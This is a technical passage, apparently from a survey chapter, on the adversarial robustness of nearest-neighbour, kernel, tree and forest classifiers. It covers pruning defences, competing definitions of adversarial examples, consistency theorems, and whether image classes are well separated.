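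A k-nearest neighbour classifier has a potential cell for every set of k training points. With k = 3 and 2,000 points, that is 1.3 billion cells, each defined by 5,991 inequalities. A forest has a potential cell for every way of choosing one leaf from each tree, so ten trees with 32 leaves each give about 10¹⁵ cells. Most of these cells are empty, but finding the nearest adversarial example for a tree ensemble is still NP-hard in general. Yang and colleagues search only the cells that contain the differently labelled training points closest to x, using 50 cells for 3-nearest neighbours and 100 for forests.

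A weaker attack can make a classifier look more robust than it is. On a dataset of Australian credit applications, an attack that moves the input towards nearby training points of the other class needed an average perturbation of 0.442 to fool the 1-nearest neighbour rule, while the exact method showed that the true average was 0.151. Wang and colleagues used an attack similar to the weaker one, so their tests may overstate robustness. The approximate search came within 0.003 of the exact average on every dataset for 1-nearest neighbour. It was less reliable for forests, where a black-box attack found closer adversarial examples on four of the nine datasets.

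The earlier triangle inequality argument also gives a lower bound on the robust radius that is fast to compute. The bound is half the difference between the distance to the nearest training point with another label and the distance to the nearest one with the predicted label. In the eight-point sample, this bound is 0.035 at x = 0.20, where the exact radius is 0.085 before pruning and 0.29 after. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) extends the bound to distances that the learner fits to the data, dividing it by a constant that limits how fast the fitted distance can change. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes a similar guarantee for classifiers that replace the training points with a small set of learned prototypes. Certifying an input is then very fast because there are few points to compare.

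### Gains and losses on nine datasets

Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets. They reduced the images to 25 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and then scaled all features in every dataset to between 0 and 1. They measured perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm and pruned at r = 0.3. For each classifier, they drew 100 test inputs that it labelled correctly and averaged the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example. The table shows this average for three defences of the 1-nearest neighbour rule, divided by the average without a defence. They measured accuracy on 200 test inputs, so differences of one or two percentage points could be due to chance.

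| Dataset | Adversarial training | Rule of Wang and colleagues | Pruning | Points kept by pruning | Accuracy before → after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.83 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 67% | 0.695 → 0.660 |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 0.61 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 71% | 0.725 → 0.685 |
| Fourclass | 0.93 | 3.09 | 3.09 | 68% | 1.000 → 0.750 |
| Half-moon | 1.05 | 2.00 | 2.78 | 57% | 0.920 → 0.840 |
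| T-shirts and shirts | 0.90 | 1.93 | 2.59 | 61% | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Australian credit | 0.64 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 93% | 0.805 → 0.820 |
| Cancer | 0.82 | 1.05 | 1.41 | 98% | 0.950 → 0.950 |
| MNIST 1 and 7 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 86% | 0.975 → 0.965 |
| Dresses and sandals | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 87% | 1.000 → 0.980 |

Pruning increased the distance on every dataset. It matched Wang and colleagues' rule on four datasets and beat it on the other five. The two probably tied because pruning would have kept any protected points anyway.

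Adversarial training, which adds attacked copies of the training points with their original labels, reduced the distance on eight datasets. An example with two points shows how this can happen. With −1 at 0.40 and +1 at 0.58, the prediction changes at 0.49. Attacks that move each point just across this boundary add a −1 copy at 0.491 and a +1 copy at 0.489. The prediction then also changes at about 0.445 and 0.535, which halves the robustness radius at each original point.

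The largest gains are less impressive than they look, because the averages leave out misclassified inputs. A constant classifier has no adversarial examples, so a rule can score well by becoming nearly constant. On the diabetes data, the 3-nearest neighbour rule predicted a single label after pruning at 0.5, which kept 370 of 568 points, while pruning at 0.3 kept 379. On fourclass, the 1-nearest neighbour rule predicted a single label after pruning at 0.5, which kept 442 of 662 points, while pruning at 0.3 kept 453.

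A smaller pruning radius can achieve most of the gain in robustness with much less loss of accuracy. On the half-moons, pruning at 0.1 increased the average distance by a factor of 2.60 and lowered accuracy from 0.920 to 0.915. Pruning at 0.3 increased that factor only to 2.78 and lowered accuracy by a further 7.5 percentage points. On most of the other datasets, however, few differently labelled points were within 0.2 of each other, so pruning at 0.1 changed little.

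On the MNIST digits, pruning at 0.3 raised the average distance only from 0.070 to 0.097. The guarantee of a distance of nearly r requires a training point very close to the input, which is rare in 25 dimensions. The guarantee is weakened further because the learner uses Euclidean distance while the adversary uses the ℓ∞ norm.

The share of training points deleted is the lowest adversarial error that any classifier could have on that training sample. UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers*, a blog post about this work, suggests regarding the deleted points as the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but their share is a poor measure of the loss of ordinary accuracy. Pruning deleted 43% of the half-moon points, while accuracy fell by only 8 percentage points.

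### Trees and forests

Training on the same pruned data also made decision trees and random forests more robust on all nine datasets. Yang and colleagues compared pruning with robust splitting, which chooses each split in a tree on the assumption that an adversary may push nearby points across it. Pruning gave the larger gain on six datasets for single trees and on seven for forests. On MNIST, however, robust splitting made single trees more robust by a factor of 3.97, compared with 1.32 for pruning.

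Pruning could reduce the accuracy of trees more than that of nearest neighbours. On the half-moons data, a single tree's accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.67. The convergence theorem does not cover ordinary trees, which use the labels to choose their splits and may put a boundary anywhere in the gap that pruning creates.

Another approach is to choose among decision trees that are almost equally accurate. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examines the set of all small trees with nearly the best accuracy. Perturbations that fooled the most accurate tree also tended to fool trees with similar predictions, but the trees whose predictions differed most were often still correct. A defender could therefore switch to one of those trees after an attack. Switching does not make any single tree robust, since an adversary who knows the new tree can attack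 it too.

### Comparisons with other robust classifiers

Zhang and colleagues compared both pruning methods with their own classifier, which fits polynomials in cells. They used three measurements of cell nuclei from 569 breast cancer cases and replaced each measurement with its rank, scaled to between 0 and 1. They averaged the test error over 17 attack radii from 0 to 0.08.

| Method | Average test error |
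|---|---|
| Polynomials in cells | 0.0635 |
| Neural network, standard adversarial training | 0.0679 |
| Neural network, TRADES | 0.0701 |
| Adversarial pruning, k-nearest neighbours | 0.0892 |
| Rule of Wang and colleagues | 0.0961 |

Both nearest neighbour methods had higher errors than the others at every radius, including zero, so part of their disadvantage is lower ordinary accuracy. High dimension does not explain the disadvantage, because the data had only three features and about 455 training cases. The result does not conflict with the r-consistency theorem, which gives no rate or estimate of how many training cases pruning needs to match the other methods.

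Some kernel methods are fairly robust without pruning. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that add up kernel votes from the training points, like the kernel classifiers here, but learn each vote's strength and sign. Across several image datasets, these classifiers were consistently more robust than neural networks with ordinary training. Their accuracy under attack was higher by up to 40 percentage points with many classes and up to 70 with two. On some datasets they came close to adversarially trained networks. These accuracies were measured using attacks rather than exact robustness radii, so they are upper bounds on astuteness. The result also depends on tuning, since earlier work found support vector machines with Gaussian kernels vulnerable.

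## Should one radius apply to every input?

Adversarial pruning and the r-optimal classifier both apply the same radius r to every input. Near a true class boundary, this can penalise a classifier for predicting the more likely label. In the running example, moving an input from 0.45 to 0.55 changes which label is more likely.

The same problem arises with images. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) compares several changes to a photograph of a rose hip, all with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. The picture still shows a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or altered colour saturation, but another change of the same size turns it into a picture of a different class. An ℓ∞ ball that includes the harmless changes also includes this one, so a classifier that labels everything in the ball a rose hip gets the new picture wrong.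 Muthukumar and colleagues therefore judge a perturbation by how far it moves the image towards other classes, relative to the distance at which the correct label would change.

### Three definitions of an adversarial example

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three definitions that researchers often confuse. Let c(x) be the true label of x. A perturbed input x′ is adversarial for a classifier f if

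- f(x′) ≠ f(x), under the prediction-change definition,
- f(x′) ≠ c(x), under the corrupted-instance definition, or
- f(x′) ≠ c(x′), under the error-region definition.

The prediction-change definition gives the boundary susceptibility. Astuteness uses the corrupted-instance definition, with the random label y in place of c(x). Only the error-region definition lets the correct label change as the input moves. If we treat the Bayes optimal classifier g as the truth in the running example, its adversarial risk at r = 0.1 is 0.2 under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, and zero under the error-region definition.

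In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it always gives the true labelling zero risk. Their most extreme example is a parity function, which labels a string of bits by whether the sum of certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label, so under the corrupted-instance definition, an adversary who can flip one bit can make the true function count as wrong on every input.

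A drawback of the error-region risk is that it requires the true label of x′. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that we usually have no labels for perturbed inputs, so we cannot measure this risk. The corrupted-instance risk requires only the label of the original input.

### No trade-off if the Bayes label must stay the same

Suggala and colleagues propose a label-preserving definition similar to Petersen and Zech's. A move from x to x′ is adversarial for f only if a reference classifier gives x and x′ the same label, and f agrees with the reference at x but not at x′. For images, the reference could be human vision. If f is already wrong at x, they count the mistake as an ordinary error, not an adversarial one.

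In the running example, let g be the reference and let f have its threshold at 0.6. At r = 0.1, the adversary can move any input between 0.6 and 0.7 to a point just below 0.6, where g still predicts +1 and f predicts −1. The adversarial risk of f is therefore 0.1. Its error-region risk is 0.3, because every input between 0.4 and 0.7 is within 0.1 of a point where f and g disagree.

If the reference is g, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. Suggala and colleagues consider a classifier that minimises

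error rate + λ × adversarial risk,

where λ ≥ 0 sets the importance of robustness. The proof is short. The Bayes optimal classifier has an error rate of R* and an adversarial risk of zero, so its total is R*. No classifier has a lower error rate, and the adversarial risk cannot be negative. Every minimiser must therefore have an error rate of exactly R*. The result also holds for the logistic loss, a standard convex substitute for the error rate, if η stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2 almost everywhere. The running example does not meet this extra condition.

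Under the usual definition, accuracy and robustness agree if some Bayes optimal rule has a boundary susceptibility of zero. Suggala and colleagues also prove that without such a rule, the minimiser is not Bayes optimal once λ is large enough. In the running example at r = 0.1, the total is 0.25 + 0.11λ for the threshold at 1/2 and 0.5 for a constant classifier, so the constant classifier is better when λ exceeds about 2.3.

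Their simulation shows the same switch. The inputs fill two squares of side 2 whose facing edges are 2 apart, and the more common label in each square has probability 0.7. They fitted linear classifiers to 100,000 examples. The ordinary error rate stayed at the Bayes error of 0.3 for ℓ∞ radii up to 1, but could rise above it for larger radii.

### Is ordinary training then enough?

Suggala and colleagues conclude that if the Bayes optimal rule is unique, ordinary training is enough for robustness, provided it can find the best of all possible classifiers. They call the rule unique if any two Bayes optimal classifiers agree almost everywhere. This condition is slightly too weak, because the earlier classifier that differs from g only at x = 0.8 agrees with g almost everywhere but has a label-preserving adversarial risk of 0.2 at r = 0.1. The conclusion requires Bayes optimal classifiers to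 agree at every point the adversary can reach.

Near-optimal accuracy is not enough either, as they show with two Gaussian classes that differ in only a few coordinates. Suppose the class means are 3 from the origin in opposite directions, and another 10,000 coordinates are noise with standard deviation 1. The Bayes optimal classifier weights the useful coordinates by the class mean and ignores the noise, which gives an accuracy of 0.9987. Adding a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 on each noise coordinate only lowers the accuracy to 0.998. But an adversary can then fool the classifier on more than 99% of inputs by changing each noise coordinate by 0.18, which doesn't affect the Bayes optimal label.

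If the extra coordinates are always zero in the data, their weights don't affect accuracy, so there is more than one Bayes optimal rule. At least one is robust, but ordinary training doesn't favour it. Suggala and colleagues analyse gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its loss. Changing the weights on the unused coordinates would not reduce the loss, so they keep their random starting values. The resulting classifier is as accurate as possible on ordinary inputs, but with high probability, small changes to the unused coordinates fool it on at least 95% of those inputs.

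### When the label should stay fixed

There are also tasks where the original label remains correct even if the perturbation crosses the boundary of g. Suppose that x in the running example is a medical test result and y is whether the patient has an illness. Changing a result from 0.55 to 0.45 does not change whether the patient is ill, but a doctor who relies on g will now be wrong for 55% of such patients instead of 45%. Over all patients, an adversary with r = 0.1 can reduce the share of correct decisions from 0.75 to 0.64. The label-preserving risk of g is zero, so it does not measure this harm.

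The choice of definition therefore depends on what the label describes. Altering an input can change the correct label if the label describes the input itself, as with the rose hip that becomes a picture of something else, but usually not if it describes the patient or object the input came from. A system may also need a stable output whichever label is correct.

Label-preserving definitions also leave the labels outside the support undetermined. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every input are equal. The true label is either the first bit or the second, and no amount of training data can show which. When an adversary flips one of these bits, the two possible rules give different labels, so any prediction is wrong under one of them. If we choose the true rule at random, every learner has an average error-region risk of at least 1/2, even though its ordinary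 error can be zero.

### Labels from the nearest supported point

One way to fill in the missing labels is to use the label of the nearest supported point. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) call the result the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes optimal classifier. Let M₊ be the set of supported points with η(x) ≥ 1/2, and M₋ the set of supported points with η(x) < 1/2. The classifier predicts +1 at any point that is at least as close to M₊ as to M₋, and −1 elsewhere.

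In the variant of the running example with inputs on [0, 0.1] and [0.9, 1], this puts the label change at 0.5, the middle of the gap. When inputs occur throughout the space, there are no gaps to fill, and the classifier is g.

They also replace the fixed ball around each input with a region that depends on the data. For an input x with η(x) > 1/2, the region Vₓ contains every point closer to x than to any supported point with η ≤ 1/2. For η(x) < 1/2, it contains every point closer to x than to any supported point with η ≥ 1/2. For η(x) = 1/2, it contains only x. In the variant with the gap, the region for the input 0.05 extends right to 0.475, halfway to 0.9.

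*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives an example that shows why a single radius can be too small as well as too large. Four equally likely inputs lie at (−1, 0.9), (−1, 1.1), (1, 0.9) and (1, 2). On each side, the lower point has one label and the upper point has the other. The two points on the left are only 0.2 apart, so no classifier can achieve a radius above 0.1 for both. A horizontal boundary at height 1 achieves a radius of 0.1 at all four points and is optimal for r = 0.1. But it passes 0.1 from the lower point on the right, which is 1.1 from the nearest point with the other label. The nearest-point rule gives that input a robustness radius of 0.55.

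### What the two theorems guarantee

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's accuracy theorem states that the new classifier's astuteness over the regions Vₓ equals the accuracy of g. If an input x in M₊ has η(x) > 1/2, any point x′ in its region is closer to x than to M₋. Since x is in M₊, x′ is also closer to M₊ than to M₋, so the classifier predicts +1 at x′. The same argument works for the other label, so the adversary gains nothing by moving an input within its region.

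This requires η to be continuous on the support, as they assume. In the earlier example with rational and irrational inputs, every point of [0,1] is at distance zero from both M₊ and M₋. The nearest-point rule then predicts +1 everywhere and is right only half the time, although g is always right.

According to their robustness theorem, no classifier with the best accuracy can have regions that are strictly larger than Vₓ at every input. As printed, the theorem fails for the running example. The region of the input 0.8 stops at 0.65, halfway to 1/2, but g predicts +1 all the way down to 1/2. We can enlarge the region of every input above 1/2 to include everything above 1/2, and do the same below, without losing astuteness. The proof assumes that an enlarged region must overlap the region of some input with the other label, but the original regions leave room between them.

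A version of the claim that uses the robustness radius does hold when M₊ and M₋ are separated. No equally accurate classifier is more robust than the nearest-point rule at every input. To see why, let p in M₊ and q in M₋ be the closest pair of points, at distance D. The nearest-point rule has a robustness radius of D/2 at both. No classifier that labels both correctly can have a larger radius at both, because their midpoint would need two labels. An equally accurate classifier can still be more robust at some inputs. In the variant with the gap, moving the decision boundary from 0.5 to 0.6 makes inputs on the left more robust and those on the right less robust, while accuracy remains 0.95.

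Any other classifier that has the best accuracy and keeps the correct label throughout the regions Vₓ must agree with the nearest-point rule at every point in them.

### The margin-canonical Bayes predictor

Chowdhury and Urner independently proposed nearly the same classifier, which they call the margin-canonical Bayes predictor. It also labels points outside the support by the nearest supported region, and it breaks ties arbitrarily. They measure robustness with balls instead of the regions Vₓ. A learner succeeds at an input if it predicts the right label there and keeps it throughout the largest ball around the input on which the margin-canonical predictor is constant. In the running example, at x = 0.8, that ball has a radius of 0.3, while Vₓ reaches only 0.15 towards the boundary.

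They also show when a single radius does little harm. Let Φ(r) be the boundary susceptibility of the margin-canonical predictor at radius r. The predictor's astuteness is at most Φ(r) below the best possible, and the accuracy of any r-optimal classifier is at most Φ(r) below that of g. In the running example, Φ(0.1) = 0.2, but both losses are actually zero.

When labels are noisy, two classifiers can have similar scores but make very different predictions. Chowdhury and Urner spread the inputs over two separate rectangles, each 2 units high. In both, +1 is slightly more likely in the upper half and −1 in the lower half. If the more likely label has probability 0.55, g has accuracy 0.55 and astuteness 0.495 at r = 0.1. A classifier that labels the whole right rectangle +1 and the whole left rectangle −1 has accuracy and astuteness 0.5. This classifier is more astute than g but disagrees with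 it on half of the inputs.

In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Chowdhury and Urner (2022) apply the idea to a finite sample by surrounding each training point with a ball. The ball's radius is half the distance to the nearest training point with a different label, so balls with different labels cannot overlap. They then draw new training points from the balls and give each one the label of its ball's centre. If each input has only one possible label, the 1-nearest neighbour rule trained on these new points still converges to the best accuracy. On this basis, they argue that robustness requirements should adapt to the data.

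Their theorem is about accuracy and does not prove that the learner reaches the adaptive robustness they define. Noisy labels would also make the balls tiny. In the earlier example with η(x) = 0.9 and 10,000 training points, a point labelled +1 is typically about 0.0005 from the nearest −1, so its ball has a radius of about 0.00025.

### Why k must grow faster than log n

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that standard learners converge when labels are noisy. They shrink the regions slightly because a finite sample cannot determine the boundary exactly. For a constant κ between 0 and 1, a point is in the reduced region of x if its distance from x is less than κ times its distance from the nearest supported point that has the other label or η = 1/2. The region extends a third of the way from x to the closest such point to x when κ = 1/2, and almost halfway as κ approaches 1.

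A learner is neighbourhood consistent if, for every distribution and every κ below 1, its astuteness over the reduced regions approaches the accuracy of g as the sample grows. The k-nearest neighbour rule has this property exactly when k/n → 0 and k grows faster than log n, which is a stronger condition than k growing without limit.

Their counterexample for slower growth is the running example. On a line, every run of k consecutive training points is the set of nearest neighbours of some point, so we can again count the groups with a wrong majority. At a distance s from 1/2, a single group has a wrong majority with probability roughly

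(1 − 4s²)^(k/2),

if we ignore a factor that shrinks much more slowly. The number of separate groups in a fixed interval is proportional to n/k.

If k is a constant C times ln n, the number of separate groups and the chance that a group has a wrong majority both change as powers of n, apart from logarithmic factors. Close to 1/2, the number of groups grows faster than the chance of a wrong majority falls. With C = 10 and a million training points, k is about 139, and a group near x = 0.4 has a wrong majority with probability 0.8%. There are 144 separate groups between 0.39 and 0.41, about one of which is wrong on average. With a hundred million points, k rises only to about 185. The probability falls to under 0.3%, but there are almost 11,000 groups, about 30 of which are wrong on average.

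In the limit, wrong groups appear everywhere within a distance of

½√(1 − e^(−2/C))

of 1/2. They affect every input in this band, as well as inputs outside it whose regions reach into it. The table gives the results for κ = 1/2. In every row, ordinary accuracy tends to 0.75.

| k | k for a million points | Half-width of the band | Limiting astuteness over the regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln n | 14 | 0.465 | 0 |
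| 10 ln n | 138 | 0.213 | 0.33 |
| 100 ln n | 1,382 | 0.070 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 ln n | 13,816 | 0.022 | 0.72 |
| Faster than any multiple of ln n | – | 0 | 0.75 |

By the same count, it is enough for k to grow faster than log n. At a distance s from 1/2, a wrong majority has probability at most exp(−2ks²), and there are at most n runs of k consecutive points. Then n × exp(−2ks²) tends to zero for every fixed s, so the band shrinks to nothing. In d dimensions the number of possible neighbour sets is still at most a fixed power of n, so the threshold remains log n.

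This requirement is much weaker than the one in Wang and colleagues' guarantee, where k is of order √(dn log n). One neighbour is still enough when the classes are well separated.

### Conditions for other weight functions

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's theorem for general weight functions strengthens Stone's conditions by requiring them to hold at every point at once, including the points an adversary might choose.

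1. The learner is consistent in the ordinary sense.
2. For every probability p > 0, take the smallest ball around each point x that has at least probability p. The total weight at x of the training points outside its ball tends to zero, even at the worst x.
3. For some group size t, which may grow with n, the combined weight of any t training points tends to zero at every x.
4. The logarithm of the splitting number is small compared with t. The splitting number counts the different groups we can form by choosing a point x and taking all training points within some distance of x that have at least some weight there.

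Groups smaller than t have too little weight to decide a prediction. A larger group probably has a correct majority if all its members lie on one side of the boundary, and condition 4 ensures that this holds for all such groups at once. For nearest neighbours, t can be √(dk log n). Condition 2 sets the size of the ball by probability instead of a fixed distance, so the ball is small where data are dense and large where they are sparse. The learner can therefore adapt to distances between classes that vary across the space.

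A kernel classifier is neighbourhood consistent if

- K is decreasing and has a finite integral over the space,
- h → 0 and nh^d → ∞,
- K(cu)/K(u) → 0 as u → ∞ for every c > 1, and
- (n/log n) × K(u/h) → ∞ for every u ≥ 0.

The decay condition is the same one that made kernels robust on separated classes. The last condition is new and prevents h from shrinking too fast. For a Gaussian kernel, h must shrink more slowly than 1/√(ln n), which is still about 0.27 with a million points. Ordinary consistency allows h to shrink much faster.

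Histogram rules still fail because of empty cells, however many points a cell is allowed to hold. In the earlier example, the histogram labels the whole empty cell from 1/4 to 1/2 as −1, while the nearest-point rule changes its label at the cell's midpoint, 0.375. The region of every +1 input within κ/4 of the cell extends into it, so astuteness over the regions tends to 1 − κ/2 instead of 1.

### The kernel experiment

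Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested two kernels on inputs from two circles in the plane. The larger circle has a radius of 1 and supplies 70% of the inputs, mostly labelled +1. The smaller has a radius of 0.2, lies off-centre inside the larger one, and supplies the rest, mostly labelled −1. Inputs on the larger circle are between 0.3 and 1.3 from the smaller one, so no single perturbation radius suits them all. Each label is wrong with probability 0.2, so the best possible accuracy is 0.8.

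They compared the exponential kernel K(u) = exp(−u), which satisfies their conditions, with the polynomial kernel K(u) = 1/(1 + u²), which fails the decay condition and also has an infinite integral in the plane. They measured ordinary accuracy, as well as astuteness over the regions with κ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

With the exponential kernel, astuteness approached 0.8 for all three values of κ, but more slowly for larger κ. With the polynomial kernel, accuracy appeared to converge but astuteness did not, and astuteness was lower for larger κ. With this kernel, a point's vote depends too little on distance for the closer circle to get the most votes throughout the region.

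The experiment was small. Each measurement averaged three trials of 20 test points, so an astuteness of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05. The largest regions reached only a third of the way to the other circle, while the theorem covers regions that reach almost halfway. The experiment did not include nearest neighbours. Checking robustness also required knowing the true circles, information that would not be available with real data. The check was reliable here because it combined a search over a grid with spacing 0.01 and a bound on how fast the classifier's votes can change.

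The experiment also suggests that the last kernel condition is stricter than necessary. It used h = 1/(10√(log n)), which satisfies the condition in the limit. But for points 2 apart, the greatest distance in these data, (n/log n) × K(2/h) exceeds 1 only when n is above 10¹⁷⁰, and the classifier was robust at far smaller n.

### No protection at a fixed radius

The regions shrink to nothing as an input approaches a change of label within the support. A learner can therefore be neighbourhood consistent and still give no protection at a radius the application requires. In the running example, such a learner converges to g, which has the same vulnerable band around 1/2.

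The next table compares the nearest-point rule with the r-optimal classifier on examples from earlier sections.

| Example | r | Nearest-point rule: accuracy, astuteness | r-optimal classifier: accuracy, astuteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example with a gap | 0.1 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Running example | 0.1 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.64 |
| Running example | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.44 | 0.50, 0.50 |
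| Oscillating η | 0.1 | 0.82, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| One strong and 900 weak features | 0.2 | 0.9995, below 0.01 | 0.95, 0.95 |

The nearest-point rule determines the labels in the gap, but it keeps all of g's predictions on the support, so it cannot help where g is vulnerable to perturbation there. A learner that converges to this rule will never trade accuracy for astuteness, even when the trade is as favourable as in the last row.

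## Does the account explain adversarial examples in neural networks?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under the strongest known attack on each. For most of them this is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One entry on the leaderboard is a network with ordinary training, which labels 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, its accuracy is 0%. The theory of the Bayes optimal classifier g suggests an explanation with two premises:

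1. Trained networks approximate g.
2. On image data, g is fragile at the radii that attackers use.

A network that agrees with g on almost all inputs must be fragile in the same places as g if g's fragility comes from label changes inside the support. The network need not share fragility that comes only from g's labels outside the support, because it can label those points differently and be just as accurate.

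### What infinitely wide and deep networks converge to

Older theorems show that some sufficiently wide network comes close to g, but they don't show how to find that network. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) studies the networks that gradient descent produces as the number of units per layer and the number of layers go to infinity. With infinite width and suitable starting weights, training a network is equivalent to fitting a kernel machine, which is a kernel classifier with learned votes. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, compares how the network's outputs at two inputs respond to small changes in the weights.

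As the number of layers also grows, the network becomes one of three simple classifiers, depending on its activation function φ, the non-linear function that each unit applies. Let z be a standard normal variable and φ′ the derivative of φ.

| Average of φ(z) | Average of φ′(z) | Limiting classifier | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not 0 | Votes that fall roughly as 1/distance^α | Yes, if α = d |
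| 0 | 0 | 1-nearest neighbour | Not with noisy labels |
| Not 0 | Any | Majority label of the whole training set, in all cases analysed so far | No |

For inputs on a two-dimensional surface, one activation function that gives a consistent classifier is

φ(x) = (x³ + (√6 − 3)x)/√12.

To explain the votes, let s be the cosine of the angle between two inputs, so s = 1 if they are identical. With this φ, each layer changes the similarity from s to (s + s³)/2.

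1. When s is close to 1, each layer roughly doubles 1 − s. If 1 − s starts at a small value δ, the two inputs stay similar for about log₂(1/δ) layers.
2. After that, s is small and each further layer roughly halves it.
3. After L layers, the similarity is therefore of order 2^(−L)/δ. The inputs lie on a unit sphere, where δ is half the squared distance between them, so the similarity falls as 1/distance². The tangent kernel falls at the same rate.

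All the votes shrink towards zero as L grows, which makes such a network useless for predicting numbers. But a classifier uses only the sign of their total, so only the ratios between votes matter.

Even the consistent networks can be less robust than g. Their votes grow without limit near a training point, so they fit every training label. By Belkin and colleagues' argument about interpolating classifiers, if labels are noisy throughout the support, almost every input ends up close to a point where the network disagrees with g. The networks can also lack robustness when classes are well separated, because the votes decay too slowly with distance. In the earlier example with 10% of inputs at −1 and 90% at +1, if votes are proportional to 1/distance, an adversary can change the prediction for the input at −1 by moving it just over 0.2, compared with 1 for the 1-nearest neighbour rule.

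These limits differ greatly from the networks people use. The popular ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, belongs to the third row of the table, yet real ReLU networks do more than predict the most common label. The theorems cover only fully connected networks, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether finite networks can be consistent. They also note that votes of this kind approach the best accuracy very slowly, at a logarithmic rate.

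The best networks must be close to g in accuracy on some benchmarks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 99.5% as the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, so g can be at most half a percentage point more accurate. The first premise is therefore reasonable for accuracy on unaltered images, but the networks may still differ from g at the points an adversary can reach.

### How far apart are classes in image datasets?

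If g were fragile on the support, images with different labels would have to be close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains some of the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

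| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training images | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The measurements exclude a handful of images from the last two datasets, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels. Every remaining measured distance between images with different labels is more than twice the attack radius, so the samples are r-separated. In CIFAR-10, for example, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one pixel value, while an attack may change each value by at most 8.

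As with two classes, a perfectly astute classifier exists for separated data with any number of classes. It predicts the class nearest to the input. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on image tasks, and that the conflict seen in practice comes from current training methods.

Their theorem requires the whole distribution to be separated, and they acknowledge that a sample cannot establish this. A sample can be very misleading in high dimension. For example, the earlier Gaussian classes have 900 dimensions, with means of 0.1 and −0.1 in each coordinate and a standard deviation of 1. If we draw 5,000 inputs from each class, the closest pair with different labels is still about 3.3 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. That is 33 times a radius of 0.1, but no classifier has an astuteness above 0.5 at that radius. The sampled points are far apart because there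 are so few of them for 900 dimensions.

The measurements therefore show only that a robust classifier exists for these images, not for all the images that could occur. Hagai and Weiss's earlier argument that a midpoint between a cat and a dog would have to show both is a better reason to expect separation in the full distribution. If the full distribution is separated, the second premise is false for the version of g that labels each point by the nearest class.

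### A ceiling based on uncertain labels

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reach the opposite conclusion. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verification method proves that the prediction is correct and constant throughout the ball of radius r, so it is a lower bound on astuteness. Zhang and Sun estimate a ceiling of 67.49% on certified robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255. The best certified accuracy they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%.

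To calculate the ceiling, they first blur the distribution by spreading the probability at each input evenly over the ball around it. They then find where the most probable label of the blurred distribution changes, count all the probability within r of such a change as lost, and add the Bayes error of the blurred distribution everywhere else.

The formula approximates the astuteness of one particular classifier, the Bayes optimal classifier for the blurred data, so it is not an upper bound for every classifier. In the running example at r = 0.25, the formula gives about 0.42, but a constant classifier has an astuteness of 0.5.

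The estimate also depends on densities that are hard to measure. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a bump of probability around each training image and adds them up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and there are only 5,000 training images per class. Bumps wide enough to connect such sparse images can also make separate classes overlap.

The two analyses differ mainly in what they assume about labels. Yang and colleagues assume that each image has one correct label and that the sample represents the support well. Zhang and Sun assume that some images have uncertain labels because photography and compression lose information. They point out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed on more than a third of them. This shows that people find small pictures hard to recognise, but not that the dataset's own labels are equally unpredictable. Zhang and Sun put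 the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST at between 3.1% and 5.2%. Even the lower figure would limit accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 96.9%, but the best networks reach 99.5%.

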